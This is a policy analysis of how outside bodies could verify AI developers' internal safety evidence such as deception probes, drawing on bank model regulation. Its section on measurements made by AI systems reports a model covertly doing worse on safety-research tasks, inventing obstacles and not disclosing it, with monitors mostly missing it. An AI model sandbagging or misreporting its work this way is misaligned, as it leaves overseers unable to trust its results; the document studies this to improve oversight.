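An oversight body needs a model's activations before it can run a planted-behaviour test or try a probe on its own examples, and the developer usually decides whether to provide them. The ECB's teams spent about three years investigating banks' models on site, while outside evaluators of AI models often have only days. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

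### What a developer controls

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; versions without safety training | Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | Activations, gradients (how small internal changes would affect the output) and custom training methods |
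| Information | Standing instructions, an outline of the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | Full internal reports and transcripts, and the make-up of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Only level 3 gives full access to activations. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this kind of access on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

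Independent recomputation means that an outside party repeats the developer's measurement on the same model, with test cases the developer did not choose. It can expose several kinds of error, depending on how much access the outsider has:

| What the developer chooses | What could go wrong | Check that would expose it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The result comes from a different version than the one customers use | Compare a digital fingerprint of the measured weights with one from the deployed model | The weights on both machines, which none of the three levels lists |
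| Layer and probe | The developer tries many and reports the best | Score all of them on new cases | Activations (level 3) |
| Test cases | They are easy, or resemble the probe's training examples | Run the probe on cases the developer has not seen | Activations (level 3) |
| Results shown | The developer leaves out unfavourable runs | Compare the report with a log of every run | Full internal reports (level 3) |
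| Software | A bug makes the scores too low | Write the program again from its description and compare the two | Activations (level 3) and the original code |

A simpler version of the check on test cases does not require the oversight body to have access to activations. The body could send its cases to the developer, which would run the probe and return the scores. However, the developer would see the cases and could later use them in training, and the body would have to trust the developer's software.

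The choice of layer and probe matters because a developer that tries enough designs will probably find one that looks good by luck. Suppose a useless probe has a 5% chance of passing a particular test. If a developer tries 20 unrelated designs, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Neighbouring layers of one model give similar results, so testing probes on 20 layers would give a useless probe fewer chances to pass by luck than 20 independent tests would. If an oversight body then tests the best-scoring probe on new cases, a useless probe has only a 5% chance of passing. This check is worthwhile even if the developer has been honest.

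Choosing which results to show can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example that concerns research speed rather than safety. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research substantially but had not doubled its speed. Readers of that report could not know that, in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

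Software errors are easy to overlook when they produce favorable results. If a program mistakenly reads the activations for the customer's question instead of the model's answer, the probe might give every conversation a low score, and the developer would report finding no deception. An outsider who ran the same program on the same conversations would get the same result. Even new conversations would not reveal the bug unless some of them contained known deception. So the oversight body should write its own program or include cases with known answers, and preferably both. It should also agree in advance on how closely the scores have to match, because different chips round numbers differently and two correct programs will rarely give identical scores.

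### A six-part pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of recomputation. They specify it in enough detail for two laboratories to run it separately:

1. The developer makes a claim that a test can decide, of the form "the model reliably does X in context C". Their example is that a model refuses detailed requests for help in making biological weapons. The verifier controls the test cases.
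2. The developer supplies three lines of evidence from inside the model. A probe predicts whether a request is of the dangerous kind. An activation-patching experiment, which replaces activations in parts of the model, identifies the parts that the refusals depend on. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that this training produced the mechanism.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds before the test. The developer and the verifier can agree on stricter thresholds but not on looser ones.
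4. The verifier recomputes the evidence in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps the weights and training data hidden from the verifier.
5. Both sides fix the computing budget in advance, for example at the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip for a day.
6. The verifier publishes a report whether it reproduced all, part or none of the evidence.

The first two lines of evidence roughly correspond to separation and influence, so the patching experiment adds something that a better probe could not. Fixing the budget prevents the developer from hiding a weak result behind more and more computation and the verifier from searching until something fails.

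The proposed threshold for the probe is an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out concealment scenarios. AUROC does not measure how many dangerous cases a probe catches at a tolerable false-positive rate. If the scores for harmless and dangerous cases are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an AUROC of 0.95 means that their averages are about 2.33 apart. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the cut-off about 2.33 above the harmless average, which is roughly the dangerous average, so the probe would miss about half of the dangerous cases. A minimum recall at a stated false-positive rate would be a better requirement.

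The threshold for patching has a similar weakness. Removing the identified parts must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 times its standard deviation. If the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point, a drop from 98% to 96.5% would be enough, even though the model would still refuse almost every request. For the comparison before and after training, any increase is enough.

A larger limitation is that the certificate can cover only claims that a test can decide. Seth and Sankarapu begin their paper with claims about hidden objectives, which they think behavioural tests support worst, but "the model has no hidden objective" does not qualify. A developer would have to replace it with a narrower claim, such as "the probe detects denials of planted objectives by enterprise customers' assistants". This is a reasonable compromise because someone can check the result, as long as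 nobody presents the certificate as evidence for the original claim.

The verifier would also follow the developer's published code and log any deviations. This makes a failure to reproduce the result easy to interpret, but it leaves the bug in the earlier example undetected. A second program, written without the developer's code, would catch that bug and need little computing. By a rough calculation, processing one fragment of text with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations, and an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed can do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. That is enough for 250 million fragments, or 250,000 conversations of 1,000 fragments each, so the developer's original 20,000 conversations would take about two hours. Patching needs far more computing, because the verifier has to run the model again for each part it wants to test.

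The enclave is the main obstacle for the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu think that enclaves can already run probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters would be too slow in current enclaves. Comparing a model before and after safety training also requires the earlier version, which developers are reluctant to share for competitive reasons. The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but many of these models are probably too large for full patching in an enclave, so for now the pilot would work best on models that regulators worry about less.

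Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They respond that three different methods are harder to fool than one, but accept that a developer could train a model to have tidy activations that pass the tests without affecting how it behaves in use. They think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if the pilot cannot make internal evidence reproducible. Their modest aim for 2028 is that a developer's submission under the European Union's AI Act could include a certificate from a 72-hour enclave audit, with the probe's AUROC, the effect of patching and a fingerprint of what ran in the enclave.

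### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number computed from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. An oversight body could use it in three steps:

1. During the test, the enclave computes the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the chip signs it.
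2. The oversight body records this hash with the other settings that affect the result, such as the numerical precision, the standing instructions and the safety filters.
3. After release, the servers that answer customers produce signed hashes of the weights they have loaded, and the oversight body compares them with its record.

The last step is difficult because a developer that sends a hash has shown only that it has the approved file, not that its servers use it. The signature has to come from hardware that checks the weights as it loads them, and enclaves cannot yet do this efficiently for the largest models. Until they can, an inspector could choose a server at random and watch the developer's staff compute the hash there. This would be weaker evidence, but to cheat reliably, a developer would have to rig every server.

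An oversight body with no access to the servers could instead send the same prompts to the tested copy and to the public service, with random word choice turned off, and compare the answers. If a substituted model answers 1% of prompts differently, a set of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. The body should send the prompts from ordinary customer accounts, since a developer could recognise the body's account and direct it to the tested version. Rounding would also cause some differences, so the body would first have to measure how often the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. Access to the output probabilities at level 2 would help, because they reveal small changes that do not alter the answer.

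The comparison would work poorly for a change like the one in the Bird Labs model, because an inspector using free accounts could send thousands of prompts without finding a difference. A hash of the weights would reveal the change at once, but not what it did. It would also miss changes outside the weights. For example, a matching hash would not show whether a customer has the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2 or those of Mythos 5.2.

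Timing is also a problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably during an evaluation of 20 working days, so evaluators may end up testing a version that nobody releases. Testing only the final version solves this but comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final-version testing could not have caught recent incidents that arose while the developer was still training the model or using it internally. An oversight body would therefore need fingerprints of the important internal versions as well as the released one.

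### Reviewers and irrelevant evidence

Access to a model is of little use if reviewers accept internal evidence without checking whether it is relevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested this in an experiment with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Yoo asked an AI auditor, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, to write reports identifying the issues in each passage and citing evidence. The instructions stayed the same, but Yoo supplied ten different versions of the evidence for each passage, which produced 600 reports.

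Some of the evidence came from inside another small model, Gemma 2 2B. It included the labels of sparse-autoencoder features that were active as the model processed the passage, and words that its activations pointed towards. In one of the ten conditions, the auditor received internal evidence from a different case, and nobody told it about the switch. Five reviewers took part in checking the results. They scored all 60 reports in each of four conditions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

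| Evidence given with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 | 3.87 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 10.13 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 | – |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 | 9.65 |

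When given internal evidence, the auditor cited far more but followed the passage less closely. It cited evidence from the wrong case almost as often as evidence from the right one, so the number of citations does not show whether a conclusion has support. The auditor preferred evidence that was easy to read, citing 93% of the available feature labels but only about 3% of the results from experiments that altered the model's activations. When the evidence came from the wrong case, it cited 96% of the labels.

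The reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case at least 4 points each for correctness and misuse. These reports were largely right about the passage but supported their findings with irrelevant measurements. The count is less surprising given that all 60 reports received the maximum score for misuse and the auditor could find the right answer just by reading the passage. More worryingly, only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions were plausible would have approved most of them.

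Reports based on both kinds of evidence were the most useful, which may mean that internal evidence helps when reviewers can compare it with something they understand. But the combined package contained 23 items on average, compared with 3 for the notes alone, so the improvement could also come from reviewers having more material.

The experiment involved two small models, and a stronger auditor might have noticed the switch. Yoo did not test human auditors. The task also differs from a safety audit because the passage contained the answer, so the auditor hardly needed the internal evidence. An audit for hidden objectives would have no such text, and a reviewer misled by irrelevant measurements would probably also reach the wrong conclusion. An oversight body could run the same test on its own staff by occasionally putting another model's probe results in a file and counting how many reviewers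 object.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026 and compared it to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations:

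| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR publishes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
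| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls its report, apart from redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI keeps more control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

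Transluce published the terms of its access in unusual detail. Its staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It will give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a public authority.

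Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This gives OpenAI a reason to confirm true statements, but if it still declines, readers would not learn what the employee said.

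These arrangements do not provide independent recomputation of activation-based claims. The access Transluce lists does not include activations. Goodfire does analyse activations, but mostly to help OpenAI's researchers improve training, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it does not give a regulator a second measurement to compare with the developer's.

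Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. The objection about authority is hard to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But an evaluator can obtain useful information without that authority. METR noticed the gap between Anthropic's public and private statements because it could read both, and it needed no legal power to point this out.

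Redactions limit how much anyone else can check. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the redacted material was not important to its conclusions except where noted. METR (2026) did more in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and judged both how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were convincing. This is a good way to handle real secrets, but readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

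This approach has limits, as a UK House of Commons committee found when it asked Anthropic about redactions in METR's report on research speed. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Both reasons may be sincere, and a legislature is probably not the best place to keep such secrets. Bank supervisors receive such information under a legal duty of confidentiality, and AI oversight could work the same way.

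Charnock and colleagues warn that sharing activations also poses a security risk, because someone with access to activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps even its weights. They think developers can reduce the risk by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a developer's own evaluators use, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. Under this rule, a developer could not normally cite a probe result that no outsider was able to rerun.

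### What officials can see or compel

The European Union has the broadest relevant powers. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though the article does not mention them.

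The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is vaguer about outside evaluators. It calls for "appropriate" access and suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think it requires only level 1 access, which would let a developer follow the Code without giving outside evaluators any activations. The Code is more specific about a developer's own evaluators. According to Apollo Research, their access should include activations, gradients and output scores where appropriate. A guideline that extended this to outside evaluators would settle much of the uncertainty without a new law.

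American states mostly require disclosure, as in two laws that *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Officials can learn from a published framework that a developer uses probes, and from an incident report that a probe missed something, but neither document lets them repeat the measurement.

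Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws and voluntary frameworks by whether outside evaluators could verify the claims each one asks for. They concluded that Article 55 was partly verifiable under special access arrangements, while SB 53 depends on access that evaluators generally lack. They note that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. The ratings depend on their judgement of how much access evaluators should have, and they checked only four of the texts directly, though these included the European and Californian ones.

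Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and could in principle include recomputing probe results. But annual audits are slow compared with the pace of releases, so auditors would mostly examine models that customers had been using for months. The audits would therefore test a developer's procedure better than any particular model.

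Federal commitments are voluntary so far. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire theirs by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards would be an obvious place to require a log of every safety measurement, because auditors need one to find omitted results.

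Congress has not passed a law on the subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which makes it the most similar of the three to how supervisors treat a bank's internal model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would come closest to giving evaluators the legal authority that Gyges finds METR lacks, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

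### Measurements made by AI systems

Developers now use AI models to do much of the measuring. For Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, Anthropic relied on an automated audit for its figures on evaluation awareness. A language model may work differently when it detects that the work concerns AI safety. Banks have hardly faced this risk, because their software calculates VaR in the same way whatever the purpose.

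*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes such a case. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, but only about 10% when it was described as safety research. It did not say that it was doing less. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

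The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. So the result does not show that the model wanted to hide unsafe behaviour, or that it would do poor work on an ordinary deception probe. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

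Poor work on a deception probe is especially hard to notice because it can look like a good result. If a model writes weak training examples for the probe, the probe will have low recall and find little deception, even when there is more to find. The developer's staff may believe the clean result and pass it on in good faith. If the same model also checks the probe, a second clean result adds little evidence.

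Planted cases are a useful defence because they test the finished probe, whoever built it. People or an unrelated model should prepare them, and the model that built the probe should not have access to them. A developer could also repeat OpenAI's comparison by giving its model the same measurement task with and without any mention of safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 500 independent graded items under each description, and more if many items came from the same task. The comparison would fail if the model could guess the real purpose from the task itself.

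An outside body that recomputes the result will probably use AI models, since it has fewer staff than the developer. For at least part of the work, it should use a model from a different company. Even models from different companies could share a bias if they were trained on similar data, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. For the most important claims, someone at the oversight body should read the code and a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

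## Biased and inconsistent risk reports

An outside party can check a developer's reported probe result by recomputing it. It is harder to find out which results the developer left out, or which measurements the developer never made because a bad answer would have been inconvenient. Economists have studied both problems at banks, using theory and data on what banks reported and what happened afterwards.

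### A bank with two models

Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, show that it can be a mistake for a regulator to see every model a bank has, even if monitoring costs nothing. In their theory, the regulator first announces how closely it will monitor the bank, which sets the probability that it will discover models the bank keeps to itself. The bank then builds its models and chooses which to reveal. The regulator allows or forbids an investment based on what it has seen, and if it allows the investment, the bank decides whether to go ahead.

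In their example, a bank owes its lenders $1. It has $1 in cash and some other assets, and it can spend the cash on a project that returns either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely situations, and nobody can tell which one is real without a model:

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Project's expected profit | Owners' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $0.30 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
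| B | 40% | $0.30 | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| C | 40% | $0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| D | 80% | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The last two columns differ because the lenders bear part of any loss. In situation B, the project fails 60% of the time, and the lenders then get assets worth $0.30 instead of the $1 they are owed. This shifts an expected loss of 0.6 × $0.70 = $0.42 onto them, so the owners have an expected gain of $0.22 on a project with an expected loss of $0.20. The owners therefore want the bank to invest in B and D, while the regulator, which also cares about the lenders, wants it to invest only in D.

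The bank can build a detailed model, which identifies the situation, or a rough one, which shows only whether the situation is A. If the regulator sees everything, the detailed model lets it forbid the project except in D, and the owners can expect 0.25 × $0.60 = $0.15. With only the rough model, the regulator knows that the project is profitable on average across B, C and D, so it allows the project in all three, and the owners can expect 0.25 × ($0.22 − $0.08 + $0.60) = $0.185. They prefer the rough model, even though using it means investing in C, where they and the lenders both lose.

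If the regulator promises to look only at what the bank shows it, the bank builds both models. It shows the rough one and uses the detailed one to avoid C:

| What the regulator sees | Models the bank builds | Where it invests | Owners' gain | Gain to owners and lenders together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Rough | B, C and D | $0.185 | $0.05 |
| What the bank shows | Both | B and D | $0.205 | $0.10 |

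So the regulator does better by not looking. But if the bank owes only $0.80, the regulator should look at everything. The owners then have less to gain from shifting losses onto the lenders, so even under full monitoring they earn more from the detailed model ($0.15) than from the rough one ($0.125) and build the detailed one.

Leitner and Yilmaz prove that closer monitoring leads the bank to produce the same amount of information or less. Full monitoring is still best when the bank itself benefits greatly from information, because the bank will build good models anyway. It is also best when the bank benefits very little, because the regulator would have to give up almost all monitoring to get better models and would then learn little from them. Partial monitoring can be better when the bank's benefit is between these extremes.

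The argument assumes that the regulator cannot order the bank to build the detailed model and can keep its promise not to look at the model if the bank builds it. That promise would be hard to keep, because a regulator that heard about a worrying hidden model just before a large investment could hardly ignore it. A bank that expected this would not build the model.

### Penalties that make honesty pay

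A bank may also know which model is right but report a more optimistic one to lower its capital requirement. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, calls this a "hidden model" problem. The paper's basic solution is to penalise a bank when its losses are unlikely under the model it reported.

Some invented figures show how this works. A safe bank has a 95% chance of low losses and a risky bank has a 70% chance. Under the standardised approach they would earn 10 and 8, so the regulator must offer each at least that much to use an internal model. It lets any bank that reports the safe model keep 10/0.95 = 10.53 if losses are low and nothing if they are high. The safe bank can then expect 10. The risky bank gets 8 if it reports honestly, and if it pretends to be safe it can expect

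0.70 × 10.53 = 7.37

so honesty pays. But if the risky bank had a 90% chance of low losses, pretending would be worth 9.47 and the penalty would fail. The regulator could still deter the bank by making a false model costly to get approved.

Penalties of this kind work only if the models make clearly different predictions about events the regulator will observe. Colliard shows that they can fail for tail risk (rare, extreme losses), because two models may make similar predictions about ordinary years and differ only about disasters. If a disaster then shows that the optimistic model was wrong, the bank that used it has too little capital and is already bankrupt, so it can't pay the penalty. The regulator could require enough capital for the bank to survive until its error shows, or pay banks for cautious reports. It could also promise to rescue only banks that had reported cautiously, but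 that would be hard to defend to taxpayers.

If a developer says its probe catches 95% of lies about tool results, an oversight body can soon check that prediction, so a penalty for being wrong could work. A penalty may work less well for a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because the claim may prove false only in rare events, and one of those could cause more damage than the developer can pay for.

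The published version, Colliard (2019), puts more weight on audits. The supervisor checks the models and also makes capital requirements depend less on what the bank reports. This reduces the bank's gain from an optimistic report, which lowers the cost of auditing. The 2015 version warns that a simple minimum ratio of capital to total lending can backfire because it forces the safest banks to lend less. Interest rates then rise, which gives riskier banks a stronger reason to report low risk and lend more. Colliard applies the same caution to minimums like the output floor. *Banks’ Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) concludes that penalties should be heaviest for the banks that reported the lowest risk.

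The theory also suggests a way to tell strategic reports from honest mistakes. If a bank chooses models to save capital, its errors should be larger when capital is scarce or when it gains more from reporting low risk. The size of honest mistakes should not depend on either condition.

### Exceptions after a fall in equity

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for this pattern at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR and its exceptions between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk after losing money should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only 1% of days. If exceptions become more frequent, the reported VaR is too low, however much risk the bank has decided to take.

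The researchers compared each bank's equity at the start of a quarter (shareholders' money as a share of total assets) with its exceptions during the quarter. When equity was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions, compared with an average of 0.54. The effect was larger at banks with large trading books and after a poor quarter for the bank's shares, when raising new capital is expensive. It was also larger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need reliable reports.

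Bad modelling also causes exceptions. To allow for this, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks that hit every bank. But some banks may still have been unprepared for the financial crisis, so that their models failed at the same time as they lost equity. This is a serious possibility because exceptions averaged 1.52 per quarter in 2007–2009, up from 0.09 in the five years before.

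Begley and colleagues' best answer to the bad-model explanation uses the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring more scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with five already faces many of these consequences. The two banks' models should be about equally good, yet banks just above the border had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Differences in modeling skill can't easily explain this gap, but it may partly reflect clustering, since a bank that has just had its fifth exception may still be in the market conditions that caused it. Begley and colleagues also ran a test that allowed for earlier exceptions, and they see it as further evidence that bad models aren't the explanation.

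They also found a possible mechanism. Reported VaR normally rises after markets become volatile, but it rose less at banks with low equity. A bank could keep its reported VaR lower without obvious manipulation by continuing to use a volatility estimate from a calmer period.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

A company often borrows from several banks, and each bank has to estimate the probability that the company will default within a year. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares these estimates using German records of individual loans. Rules introduced in 2007 allowed large banks to use their own estimates to determine how much capital they needed for their loans, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore affected its capital requirements for some loans but not others, and it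 reported estimates for both.

A full working-paper version, by Behn and colleagues (2021), gives these figures for 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

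The loans with lower reported risk defaulted more often. The researchers' rough calculation was that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans if the requirement had used actual default rates.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrowers, so the main test compares estimates for the same firm in the same year. Banks whose estimate set the capital requirement put a firm's probability of default 22% to 29% lower than banks whose estimate did not. For a typical firm, the lower estimates reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

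Several results count against honest error as the explanation. Supervisors approved the better-tested models first, so the approved models should have been more accurate. The estimates were also lower at banks with less capital and at banks that depended more on lending. The gap was largest for firms with a low estimated risk, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues also found that underestimation was worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom, which makes it less likely that rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting their models.

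One innocent explanation can't be fully ruled out. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new rules, and most of the problem came from new loans. A firm looking for a loan may get the best offer from the bank whose model gives it the lowest risk estimate. The winning bank's estimate will then be too low on average, even if every bank is honest. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they point out that banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

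### How modelling choices lower the figure

These studies show that the reports were too low but say little about how banks did it. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, looked at choices that the rules leave open. They found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. An earlier draft by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova gives effect sizes for 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019:

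| Choice | More conservative option | Reported VaR | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo, which generates random scenarios, instead of only replaying past price movements | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Ten-day figure | Scale up a one-day VaR instead of calculating ten days directly | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| Price history | Use more than the required year | 50% higher | 38% more, mostly because of 2008 and 2009 |

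Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to choose the conservative options. Backtesting did little to discourage a moderate bias, because exceptions were so rare outside the crisis that even a less conservative model seldom left the green zone.

It is easier to imagine honest reasons for these choices than for the German default estimates. Monte Carlo simulation is more work, and a bank short of capital may also be short of money for modelling. Banks also seldom changed their method or their length of price history, so some of the comparisons are between different banks, which may differ in other ways. The published version adds that banks with a more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk, which is a problem for a supervisor even if no bank intended it.

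Supervision seems to have made some difference. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 model changes that supervisors had approved, about 60% of which lowered the bank's requirement. Banks with low equity were less likely to adopt a stricter model, but no more likely to get a looser one approved. In countries with more supervisors per bank, weak and strong banks made more similar choices. But *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a later draft of Sizova's paper, found that banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to report a switch to a stricter model. After American regulators changed the rules to capture market risk better, the affected banks' reported risk fell by 35% and underreporting rose by 50%.

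### Different answers for identical portfolios

Banks can also report different risks for the same portfolio without trying to lower the figure. In 2013 the Basel Committee published exercises in which banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified trading portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million at one bank to about €34 million at another. Some of the variation arose because supervisors had set different multipliers, and much of the rest came from modelling choices such as the length of the price history. A second exercise later that year used more complex portfolios, and the results varied more.

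The Committee also asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though for 22 of the banks the effect was less than one point.

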